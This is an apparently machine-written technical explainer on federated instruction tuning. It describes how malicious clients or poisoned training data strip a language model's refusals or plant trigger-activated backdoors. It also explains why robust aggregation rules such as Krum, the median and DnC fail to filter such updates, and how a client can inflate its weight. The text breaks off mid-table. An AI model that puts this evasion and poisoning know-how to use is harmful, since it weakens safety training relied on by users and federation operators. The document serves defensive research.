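# Detecting and Filtering Malicious Contributions in Federated Instruction Tuning

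## How federated instruction tuning works and how bad data gets in

Federated instruction tuning trains one language model to follow instructions, using data that several organisations or devices hold and do not share. Each participant (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends the result to a coordinator (the server), which merges the results into a shared model. The general technique, federated learning, is about ten years old. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving personal data on people's phones and building a shared model from updates that the phones compute. Hospitals, banks and government laboratories have since adopted it because law, contract or secrecy rules stop them from pooling their records.

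Because the training data stays with the clients, whoever is responsible for the finished model cannot read the examples it learned from. If one client's examples train the model to help with harmful requests, or to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, the server merges that client's update with the others, and the basic procedure does not detect the problem. A defender has to find such contributions from indirect evidence, and the evidence available depends on how the training works.

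### Instruction tuning

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, produces a model that continues text. Instruction tuning then trains it to do what a user asks. The developer collects instructions, each paired with a desired response, and trains the model to produce that response when it receives the instruction. An ordinary pair might match "Explain why bread dough rises" with two sentences about yeast giving off gas. In pairs that teach refusal, the instruction might ask for a message that will trick an elderly neighbour into revealing her bank password, and the response declines and offers to explain how to recognise such messages.

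*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) calls the bread pair "normal" and the password pair "aligned". If the response in the password pair had contained the deceptive message, the pair would be "unaligned", which means a harmful instruction with a response that complies.

Training on any of these pairs is the same operation. Client $k$, with $n_k$ pairs of instruction $x_i$ and response $y_i$, adjusts the trainable parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

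$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the response in the data, even if that response is harmful, because no term in the loss measures harm. This is a weakness even without an attacker. The survey *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model trained only to follow instructions may still give harmful outputs, so developers often add a separate stage of training on human values.

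### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In the version that Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, describe, the parties exchange only an adapter, a small set of trainable matrices attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed. A round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current adapter to the clients.
2. Each client trains the adapter on its own instruction pairs.
3. Each client uploads its trained adapter. The difference between what it received and what it sends back is its update for the round.
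4. The server averages the uploads, giving larger datasets more weight, and the average becomes the adapter for the next round.

The averaging rule in step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from the 2016 paper. If $P^t$ is the shared adapter in round $t$, $P_k^t$ is what client $k$ uploads, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all clients, then

$$P^{t+1} = \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}P_k^t = P^t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(P_k^t - P^t\right).$$

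The two forms are equal because the weights sum to one.

Suppose three clients hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples, so that their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Follow a single number in the adapter that starts the round at 0.10. After local training the clients upload 0.20, 0.15 and −0.40. The new shared value is

$$0.6(0.20) + 0.3(0.15) + 0.1(-0.40) = 0.125.$$

Without the smallest client, it would have been about 0.183. That client has only a tenth of the data, but it cancelled most of the movement that the other two clients had in common, and it can do so again next round.

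A client can also increase its weight by overstating how many examples it has. The server doesn't hold the clients' data, so in the plain protocol it uses whatever $n_k$ each client reports. In this example, if the smallest client claims 9,000 examples, its weight rises to one half and the shared value becomes about −0.108, even though the honest clients were moving it toward a positive value.

If every client takes exactly one full-batch training step per round, it matters very little which client holds the poisoned examples. The factor $n_k/n$ in the average cancels the $1/n_k$ in the loss, so each example affects the shared model with weight $1/n$, just as it would in a pooled dataset. This equivalence holds only roughly for real clients, which take many steps between uploads, a practice McMahan and colleagues found cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It doesn't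 hold at all for a client that makes up its upload instead of training honestly. That client's influence depends on its weight and on how large an update the server will accept.

Weights can be very uneven in practice. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) divided 3.3 million chemistry instruction pairs by topic among four US Department of Energy supercomputers. Aurora, with the chemical-reaction tasks, had 1,925,903 pairs, and Polaris, with property prediction, had 78,319. Weighting by dataset size gives Aurora about 58% of the average and Polaris about 2%, so a malicious contribution from Aurora would carry more weight than the other three combined.

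### LoRA, and why only two matrices travel

The usual adapter comes from *LoRA* (2021), whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a correction, which it builds from two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA.$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and one column per layer input, and $B$ has one row per layer output and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. The constant $s$ controls how much the correction contributes (*Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation*, 2025). Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves as if it had no adapter.

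The adapter has far fewer parameters than the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8 as typical sizes. At those sizes, the full matrix has 16,777,216 entries and the adapter has $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$, or 1/256 as many.

Every party already has an identical copy of $W_0$, and nobody changes it, so clients only need to send $A$ and $B$. The smaller upload can determine whether a project is feasible for hospitals on ordinary network links. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model with 8.03 billion parameters, which would require each site to send 29.92 GB per round at full precision. Their adapter had 41.9 million parameters, which cut the upload by 99.48%, to roughly 0.16 GB. Some variants send even less. FedSA-LoRA uploads only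 $A$, but it did badly in the same medical tests, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.298 on one set of clinical notes, compared with 0.898 for the best method that sent both matrices.

Because the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately, the shared model only approximates the average of the clients' models. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and two clients of equal weight have $B=1$, $A=1$ and $B=3$, $A=3$. Their corrections, the products $BA$, are 1 and 9, which average to 5. The server instead averages each factor to get 2 and 2, so its correction is 4. For anyone inspecting uploads, the raw numbers are also an imperfect guide to an upload's effect, because doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves the client's model behaviour unchanged.

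### Who does this, and at what scale

Federations are either cross-silo or cross-device. Cross-silo federations link a modest number of organisations that each have a lot of data and computing power and normally stay for the whole of training. Cross-device federations use very many phones or other small devices, which join and leave during training.

The difference between cross-device and cross-silo federations affects what a server can learn about its participants. Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, across devices. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a Japanese model on the company's older system took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. About 8.5 million distinct devices contributed, each appearing two or three times on average. A server can hardly build a track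 record for a device from so few appearances, whereas in a cross-silo federation the same few participants return every round.

Published work from 2025 and 2026 describes production systems that are related to federated instruction tuning but differ from it. The clearest case is a joint project of Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three US nuclear-security laboratories. Their prototype, described in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* in December 2025, averaged model weights while each laboratory's data stayed where it was. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, report that the laboratories have since put the workflow into production on classified machines and trained models on proprietary data. But the laboratories exchange full weights, not adapters. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*,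 also lists continued pretraining (more text prediction on raw documents) as working, but supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, as still under evaluation. Kotevska and colleagues expect a move to adapters or similar shortcuts once models reach a trillion parameters, because sending full weights will no longer be practical.

The Gboard models, by contrast, suggest and correct words as people type. The largest that Google has trained on its newer system has 10 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a small instruction-following model. Google also sees uses for larger models. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes privacy-preserving synthetic data as a way to improve both small and large language models for the keyboard. Daly and colleagues report that Apple built a federated system that led to models for Siri's speech recognition and for Apple's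 own keyboard.

Federated instruction tuning appears mostly in trials. In the chemistry run across four supercomputers, the shared model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, lower than any single facility's model reached, but the data were public and the researchers had split them up themselves. The medical study used clinical notes from several institutions, but it was an experiment, not a live hospital network. Hospitals might still want such a network, because the federated model scored 0.860 on linking medical terms in one set of notes, while a model trained at a single site scored 0.648. Several frameworks already support instruction tuning, according to *FlowerTune* (2025), a benchmark for federated fine-tuning, so a lack of software is not an obstacle. Because most federated instruction tuning has been done in trials, nearly all the evidence defenders have about attacks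 and defences in this setting comes from simulated federations.

### How bad data gets in

The case researchers have studied longest is the malicious client, whose operator joins the federation to damage the shared model. Ye and colleagues assume a fairly restrained attacker who trains normally but on unaligned pairs, either from public safety datasets or written by another language model. A less restrained attacker could also alter the adapter after training, inflate the client's example count, or lie in response to any server query.

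An outsider can also break into an honest organisation's systems. An intruder who controls the training software or the upload has every power of a malicious client, and the server has no reason to treat the two differently, except that the organisation is a victim and will probably help once someone tells it about the break-in. If the intruder reaches only the stored training data, the software still runs as intended and reports accurately on the data it finds. Third-party code is one plausible way in. Kotevska and colleagues point out that organisations increasingly run other people's programs on their sensitive data. They are concerned about leaks, but a program that can read training data may well be able to change it too. They favour having publishers and independent reviewers sign each program, with each site deciding whose signatures to trust.

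The shared model can also be compromised when the server and every client act in good faith, because an honest client may train on poisoned data. Companies gather training pairs from user conversations, crowd-work platforms and third-party datasets, and anyone who contributes to those sources can plant examples without breaking into a client's systems. Zhao and colleagues base their threat model on such "malicious users", who control what they submit but take no part in the training.

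Older defences are poorly suited to this last case. Many assume that fewer than half the clients are bad, but planted examples from a popular source may reach every client. (Zhao and colleagues do assume that most of the data overall are clean, but allow that most examples at some clients may be poisoned.) Older defences also tend to discard a suspect client's whole update. If a few per cent of a hospital's examples are poisoned, the rest of its data is lost too, even though the hospital would presumably have removed the bad examples if told about them.

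Screening data inside the client depends on the client's cooperation. An honest client will run the screening program on its own data and act on the result, so the check is strong protection against planted data. It offers almost no protection against a hostile operator, who can skip the program or run it on a clean decoy set and report no problems.

### What the attacker wants

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two main aims of attacks on instruction tuning by whether the bad behaviour depends on a trigger in the input.

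One aim is to make the model stop refusing harmful requests in general. A model that used to decline to write a message tricking a neighbour out of her password now writes it for anyone who asks. Ye and colleagues' attacker has this aim, but also wants the model to behave normally on normal instructions. In their experiments, the attack lowered the safety rate (the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers safely) by as much as 70%.

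The other aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. A backdoored model might give sensible cooking advice but return a fixed nonsense reply whenever a question mentions a silver teapot. Zhao and colleagues describe such a model as having two mappings, one from clean inputs to their proper outputs and one from any input with the trigger added to the attacker's chosen output. The trigger can be much subtler than an odd phrase. Li and colleagues' survey includes long templates, whole topics and cues that carry over from one language to another.

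A loss of refusals is much easier to test for than a backdoor. Anyone with a list of harmful prompts can measure it, because it affects every user. A backdoored model will pass the same test unless the tester happens to use the trigger. An attacker can also combine the two aims, so that the model refuses harmful requests from everyone except people who know the trigger phrase.

However, a loss of refusals does not prove an attack. Li and colleagues report in their survey, from their own experiments, that fine-tuning on benign examples can weaken a model's safety training. A client whose adapter makes the model more compliant may hold poisoned data, or it may just hold thousands of helpful answers about chemistry and no refusals.

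### What each party can see

What a detection method can examine depends on which party in the training runs it. In the plain protocol, the server receives each client's adapter separately and can compare them, but it cannot read any of the training examples. Because it also has the base model, it can attach one client's adapter and prompt the resulting model.

Many federations limit that view because updates can leak the data behind them. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, lets the server learn only the combined update. In Google's newer system for Gboard, devices upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. Only programs named in a public log can process the data, and they run inside secure hardware that prevents the operator from accessing it. In principle, one of those programs could screen every example for poison if Google published it before the devices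 uploaded, but Daly and colleagues describe the system as a privacy measure and don't report using it this way.

| Party | Training examples | One client's update | Combined update | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own | Its own | Yes, as the next round's adapter | Shared model and its own trained copy |
| Server, plain FedAvg | None | Every client's | Yes | Shared model, and the base model with any one client's adapter |
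| Server, secure aggregation | None | None | Yes | Shared model only |
| Operator of Gboard's newer system | Encrypted, unreadable | None | Only what the published program releases | Released models |
| Outsider who supplies data to a client | What they supplied | None | None | Finished model, if the public can use it |

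## Why comparing client updates misses harmful instruction data

The oldest defences, called robust aggregation, compare the updates that clients send to the server and limit the influence on the shared model of any that lie far from the rest. Much of the theory comes from distributed computing, where a "Byzantine" machine is one that may send anything, through a fault or malice.

Robust aggregation can stop clients that send extreme values. It has worked poorly against clients that train normally on harmful instruction pairs, mainly because their updates are not far from other clients' updates.

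### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client, one that can upload a made-up update, can force any weighted average of the updates to any value it chooses. They proposed Krum, a rule that picks one client's update and discards the others.

Let $n$ now stand for the number of updates the server receives in a round, and $f$ for the number of malicious clients it wants to withstand. Krum gives each update $u_i$ a score, the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it:

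$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 .$$

Krum selects the update with the lowest score and breaks ties by choosing the client with the lower identification number. The score leaves out distant updates because, if it counted them all, some malicious clients could send extreme values to shift the centre of the whole group, and an accomplice could submit an update at the new centre and be selected. Krum's proof requires $2f+2<n$, so withstanding two malicious clients requires at least seven updates. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates instead of keeping only one.

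*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each number in the update separately. The coordinate median takes the clients' middle value for each number. The trimmed mean sorts the clients' values, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest.

An example in which each client sends a single number illustrates all three rules. Five honest clients send 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, which differ because their data differ. Two malicious clients send 1.2 and 1.3. With $n=7$ clients and $f=2$ malicious ones, Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbors, so the score for 1.2 is $0.1^2+0.2^2+0.3^2=0.14$.

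| Value sent | Client | Krum score | After trimming two from each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Honest | 0.83 | Dropped |
| 0.8 | Honest | 0.29 | Dropped |
| 1.0 | Honest | 0.17 | Kept |
| 1.2 | Malicious | 0.14 | Kept |
| 1.3 | Malicious | 0.14 | Kept |
| 1.5 | Honest | 0.38 | Dropped |
| 2.0 | Honest | 1.38 | Dropped |

The two malicious values tie for the best Krum score. The median is 1.2, which is one of the malicious values, whereas the median of the honest values alone would be 1.0. Trimming keeps both malicious values and drops four of the five honest ones.

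On this one number the result does no harm. The trimmed mean is about 1.17, and the honest average is 1.16. But an adapter has millions of numbers, and Krum takes all of them from the one update it picks. If every honest client sends 0 for a second number and both malicious clients send 0.3, the malicious scores rise to 0.32. The best honest score rises to 0.35, because two of that client's three nearest neighbours are malicious. Krum still picks a malicious update, and the second number in the shared model moves by 0.3. Plain averaging would have moved it by less than 0.09, so here the defence more than triples the attackers' effect.

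The median and the trimmed mean would both return 0 for the second number, but only because the honest clients agree on it exactly. When the honest clients' values differ, malicious clients can shift the result within the range of those values, as they did when they moved the median from 1.0 to 1.2.

### The rules against unaligned data

Ye and colleagues were the first to test these rules on federated instruction tuning, in a 2024 preprint that was published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They started from a version of Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, that had no safety training. Ten clients held 500 examples each, and three of the clients were malicious. In each of 100 training rounds, the server drew three clients at random, and each of them trained a LoRA adapter for ten steps.

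The honest clients held conversations between people and chatbots from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients held unaligned pairs, which are easy to obtain, from either the BeaverTails dataset or a machine-generated set. To measure safety, the researchers gave the finished model harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and used MD-Judge, a language model trained to classify responses, to identify which answers were safe.

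With LMSYS-Chat and no attack, the model answered 66.15% of the harmful requests safely. With three malicious clients using BeaverTails, the figure fell to 25.96%. The helpfulness score hardly changed, from 4.19 to 4.14, so tracking only helpfulness would not have revealed the attack.

Ye and colleagues then replaced plain averaging with six robust aggregation rules: Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, DnC, FoolsGold and Residual. DnC finds the direction along which the updates vary most and removes the clients that are outliers in that direction. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar, because one attacker may be running several clients. Residual fits a trend through the clients' values for each parameter and gives less weight to clients far from it. Safety rates under the six rules ranged from 23.65% to 27.88%, and four were lower than the rate under plain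 averaging.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Safe-FedLLM* on a newer model, Llama 3.1-8B, with the same datasets, number of clients and sampling. The attack did more damage this time, cutting safety from 75.77% to 14.81%. Multi-Krum, the best of seven older rules, raised it only to 20.58%. The researchers also tried two rules that were not in the earlier test, FLAME and LASA. FLAME groups updates by direction, caps their size and adds noise, while LASA thins out the updates and filters them layer by layer.

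The table gives the MD-Judge safety rate, in per cent, with three of ten clients malicious and holding BeaverTails data.

| Rule | Ye and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat | Ye and colleagues, WildChat | Tao and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat | Tao and colleagues, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 66.15 | 43.27 | 75.77 | 53.85 |
| Plain averaging | 25.96 | 12.31 | 14.81 | 7.88 |
| Krum or Multi-Krum | 27.88 | 9.42 | 20.58 | 4.42 |
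| Median | 23.85 | 10.58 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 14.04 | 11.35 | 5.96 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 7.12 | 16.92 | 6.35 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 10.96 | 18.08 | 7.69 |
| Residual | 23.65 | 10.77 | 12.12 | 7.31 |
| FLAME | – | – | 18.46 | 5.96 |
| LASA | – | – | 16.73 | 5.38 |

In the WildChat test on the newer model, all seven rules left the model less safe than plain averaging did. Having fewer attackers did not help much either. With LMSYS-Chat and two malicious clients, plain averaging still gave 20.77%. The helpfulness score rose from 2.72 to 3.18 when three clients attacked.

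Small differences in safety between rules probably mean little. Ye and colleagues also ran their six rules on WildChat with no attacker, and safety ranged from 40.00% to 46.15%, against 43.27% for plain averaging. Changing the rule can therefore move the score by about three points even without an attack, so Krum's gain of 1.92 points in the main test is not good evidence that it caught any attackers.

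According to the abstract of the same work, existing defences improve results by at most 4 percentage points, but its tables include larger gains. With the generated harmful data and LMSYS-Chat, Krum raised the MD-Judge rate from 11.35% to 16.73%. The differences are larger on a cruder measure that searches the responses for fixed strings. DnC raised that score from 36.15% to 56.73% with two malicious clients out of ten, but lowered it from 54.81% to 47.88% with one. A defender can't rely on a rule this inconsistent, and even the best of these scores was far below the 79.04% that the model reached without an attack.

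### How much of the failure comes from sampling

Both experiments were hard on the robust rules for a reason unrelated to language, because the server compared only three updates per round. When three of ten clients are malicious and the server draws three at random, 22 of the 120 possible draws contain at least two malicious clients. Malicious clients therefore formed the majority in roughly 18 of the 100 rounds, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can work in those rounds.

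Krum has another problem when there are only three updates. If the server allows for one attacker, then $n-f-2=0$ and there are no neighbours to measure distances to. The condition $2f+2<n$ also fails, since four is not less than three. Krum's 2017 guarantee therefore did not cover whatever Ye and colleagues ran under that name.

A rule for filtering client updates that works in four rounds out of five may still fail to keep the model safe, because a few bad rounds can do lasting harm. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), three malicious clients trained alongside nine honest ones for about five rounds and then left. By then the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, had reached as much as 57% on one benchmark and 65% on another. The rate changed little as the honest clients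 continued training alone.

The same work also includes a fairer test of the rules, in which three malicious and twelve honest clients took part in every round, so honest clients always had a large majority. The model, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, already had safety training and answered only 1.3% of AdvBench's harmful requests before the attack. When the honest clients all held medical exam questions, the attack success rate reached 83.5% under plain averaging and 84.5% under the median, so sampling can't fully explain why the attack works. Any explanation also has to account for two other rules in that test, which stopped the attack almost completely.

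### Why harmful updates blend in

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to what the two kinds of client are training the model to do. Their argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary instruction pairs train the model to answer directly and in detail.
2. Unaligned pairs train the model to do the same thing, on harmful subjects.
3. Clients with similar training objectives produce similar updates.
4. Robust rules judge clients only by comparing their updates.

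If all four hold, robust rules have no way to tell the malicious clients from the honest ones.

In a standard attack on image classifiers, malicious clients label pictures of cats as dogs. Honest clients label similar pictures as cats, so the two groups push the model in opposite directions on the same inputs. With instruction data, by contrast, a client that trains the model to explain how to make a sandwich and one that trains it to explain something dangerous are both teaching it to give a full answer.

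The fourth premise is true by definition, and the second is hard to dispute. The first is true of most honest data but not all. Honest clients may also hold refusals, which push the model's response to harmful requests in the opposite direction from unaligned pairs. The honest chats in this experiment very likely contained some refusals, because the base model had no safety training yet answered two thirds of the harmful requests safely after tuning on LMSYS-Chat. The honest and malicious data therefore conflicted to some extent, and the resulting updates should have differed at least a little.

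To test the third premise, Ye and colleagues set up a more varied federation with two clients on each of three honest and two harmful datasets. At round 100 they measured the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity map had no visible blocks that separated honest from malicious clients. Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients, and FoolsGold, DnC and Residual gave some weight to malicious ones.

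The map supports the explanation, but it covers only the last round. By then the learning rate had decayed and the shared model had probably already learned much of the harmful data, so the malicious clients had less to add. Similarity over the whole update can also miss a small but consistent difference.

Tao and colleagues found such a difference. They looked only at the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer and plotted honest and malicious updates using a projection that uses the known labels to pull the groups apart. The groups separated in the plot. Such a projection tends to exaggerate separation, but a classifier they trained on labelled updates also identified malicious clients in simulated federations. Ye and colleagues' description of the two kinds of model as "indistinguishable" is therefore too strong. Their evidence shows that the updates are hard to tell apart by general similarity.

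A simple model makes the two findings compatible. Write client $k$'s update as

$$u_k = c + t_k + m_k h,$$

where $c$ is what all clients teach in common, $t_k$ reflects the topics and style of that client's data, and $h$ is the extra push toward answering harmful requests. The switch $m_k$ is 1 for a malicious client and 0 for an honest one. If $h$ is at right angles to the differences in topic, the squared distance between two honest clients is $\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert^2$, and between an honest and a malicious client it is $\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert^2+\lVert h\rVert^2$.

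Suppose, with invented numbers, that the topic term is typically about 10 and $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is 1. Krum then compares distances of about 10 with distances of about 11, and ordinary variation between clients hides the gap. Someone who knows the direction of $h$ can measure each update along it, ignore the topics, and get 0 or 1. Labelled examples could therefore reveal a difference that comparing clients with each other doesn't.

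### What uneven data do to the comparison

If this explanation is right, harmful updates should stand out more when the honest clients' data are alike, because the topic term shrinks. *PEFT-as-an-Attack!* tests this with fifteen clients. The twelve honest clients held medical exam questions in one run and mathematics problems in another. In a third run, six held the medical questions and six held the mathematics problems. The three malicious clients always held unaligned pairs from BeaverTails. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench in per cent, where lower is better.

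| Rule | Medicine only | Mathematics only | Half medicine, half mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates. ClippedClustering caps the length of each update, groups the updates by direction and keeps the largest group. ClippedClustering nearly eliminated the attack when the honest clients all had the same kind of data, even though it uses no labelled examples and has no access to the data. It failed completely when the honest clients were split between two subjects.

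These rules probably work better when the twelve other clients have similar data because those clients form one large group that leaves out the three malicious ones. Two sets of six don't form a single large group, and if the malicious clients are grouped with either set, their updates go into the average. DnC probably fails in the mixed run for a related reason. It removes clients that stand out along the direction of greatest variation, and with two subjects that direction is likely to separate medicine from mathematics.

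DnC's result on mathematics data alone doesn't fit this account. All twelve honest clients had similar data, yet the attack success rate under DnC was 85.5%, far worse than under plain averaging. Presumably DnC removed honest clients and left the malicious ones with a larger share. Similar data therefore don't guarantee that a rule will work, and a rule that works perfectly in one federation can do worse than plain averaging in another.

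The median had little effect in any of the runs. It treats each number separately, so it cannot use a pattern that is faint in each number but consistent across millions of them.

Real federations will usually look more like the mixed run. Organisations join partly because they hold different data, as in the chemistry project, where each of four supercomputers had its own set of tasks. The single-subject runs were also unusually easy because exam questions and mathematics problems look very different from harmful chat. LMSYS-Chat resembles harmful chat much more closely, and DnC failed on that dataset.

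### What no aggregation rule can do

The original proofs for the robust rules assume that honest clients are similar. Yin and colleagues assume that all clients' data come from one distribution. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws around the same true gradient (the direction that training should follow) and lie close to it. For ten clients, three of them malicious, their formula requires an honest update's typical deviation from the true gradient to be less than about a ninth of the gradient's length. Clients with different topics are unlikely to come close to meeting this condition.

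Later work dropped the assumption of common data and asked what a rule can still promise. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule $F$ robust with coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every possible set $S$ of $n-f$ honest clients,

$$\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar u_S\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\bar u_S$ is the average of the honest updates. The guarantee is that the rule's output will be close to this average, but the allowed distance grows as the honest clients differ more from one another.

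In the seven-client example, the honest values have a variance of about 0.28. The median's squared error is 0.0016, and Krum's is about 0.02 even if it picks 1.3. Both errors are far below the variance, so both rules did very well by this standard, even though they put malicious values straight into the shared model. The guarantee limits how far the result can move, but it doesn't restrict which client's data moves it or what the model does afterwards.

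$\kappa$ also has a lower limit. Suppose seven of ten clients send 0 and three send 1, and the server knows that up to three may be malicious. If the three that sent 1 are the attackers, the honest average is 0. If they are honest clients with unusual data, and three of those that sent 0 are the attackers, then the honest clients sent four 0s and three 1s, and their average is 3/7.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. In the first case, the honest clients agree, so their variance is zero. The promise then allows no error, and the answer has to be 0. In the second case, an answer of 0 has a squared error of 9/49 and the honest variance is 12/49, a ratio of 3/4. In general, the ratio is $f/(n-2f)$, and Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that no rule can have a smaller $\kappa$.

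Better rules can get closer to the limit. The same work proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, before applying a rule such as Krum or the median. The combination matches the best possible $\kappa$ up to a constant factor. Multi-Krum had no such guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, with bounds never worse than Krum's. But both results concern how accurately a rule estimates the honest average, which helps little against malicious updates that already lie among the honest ones.

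Errors in single rounds carry through to the finished model. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that for any training algorithm there is some set of client losses on which the final error is at least of the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share of clients and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest gradients differ. More training doesn't reduce this minimum error. Their reasoning, as in the ten-client example, is that the server can't tell whether a strange update comes from an attacker or from an honest client with rare data.

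Uneven data also lower the number of attackers that a federation can survive. Researchers had long put the limit at just under half the clients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the differences between honest gradients grow with the size of their average gradient $\nabla L$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i-\nabla L\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 .$$

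$H$ is the set of honest clients, $G$ is the part of the disagreement that remains when training converges, and $B$ controls how fast disagreement grows with the gradient. Under this condition the malicious share has to stay below $1/(2+B^2)$. Below that threshold, the unavoidable error is proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

With three malicious clients out of ten, the fraction in front of $G^2$ is 0.75 when $B=0$ and 3 when $B=1$. At $B^2=4/3$ the denominator reaches zero, and no algorithm can guarantee anything. Ye et al. and Tao et al. used the same share of attackers but don't report $B$, so it is unclear whether their federations were below that limit.

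Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues observed the lower threshold in a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave each honest client images of a single digit and tried Krum, the median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean, each with nearest-neighbour mixing. All four failed once malicious clients exceeded a quarter of the total.

### What the rules cost honest clients

Robust rules can harm a model even when no client is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data divided unevenly among twenty honest clients, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 89.90% for Krum, 82.60% for the geometric median and 80.36% for the coordinate median. The models trained with these three rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. In an instruction-tuning federation, a robust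 rule might ignore the only client with paediatric records, or the only one whose data contain refusals. In the second case, the defence itself would make the model less safe.

Their remedy is bucketing, in which the server puts clients into small random groups, averages the updates in each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, the median's accuracy rose from 80.36% to 95.59%. Averaging makes the groups more alike than the individual clients were, but it also lets one malicious client contaminate a whole group. With groups of two, the share of contaminated groups can be twice the share of malicious clients. If three of ten clients are malicious, up to three of the five groups may be contaminated, leaving the rule without an honest majority.

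Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that their lower bound can be avoided when the model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink toward zero as training proceeds, so honest clients agree more and more, and an attacker whose updates keep pointing in another direction becomes easier to spot. The proof also requires the honest clients' disagreement to be small compared with the average gradient, and the more attackers there are, the smaller it has to be.

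Adapter training might meet the first condition. An adapter with 40 million parameters can probably fit a few thousand examples exactly, although developers usually stop training well before then to avoid memorisation. But fitting the honest data well doesn't determine how the model responds to harmful requests. If the honest examples contain few refusals, many different adapters will fit them equally well, and some will comply with a request to trick a neighbour out of her password. The theorem guarantees that training approaches a point where the honest clients' loss stops improving, but an adapter that has lost its refusals can also be at such a point.

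## Finding poisoned examples when the training data can be read

A client can read its own training data, but the server can't. A company that trains a model alone on data it has bought or downloaded can also read that data, and researchers developed most of the available screening methods for this case. Some methods use only the text of each instruction-response pair. Others use a model's internal activity while it processes the pair, or the change that training on the pair would make to the model.

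Reading the training data is of limited help, because poisoned examples can look ordinary, and ordinary ones can also do damage. None of these six invented pairs has an openly harmful response.

| Name | Instruction | Response | Effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Explain why bread dough rises | Two sentences about yeast giving off gas | Harmless |
| Birth year | From this paragraph, when was the chemist born? | 1959 | Harmless |
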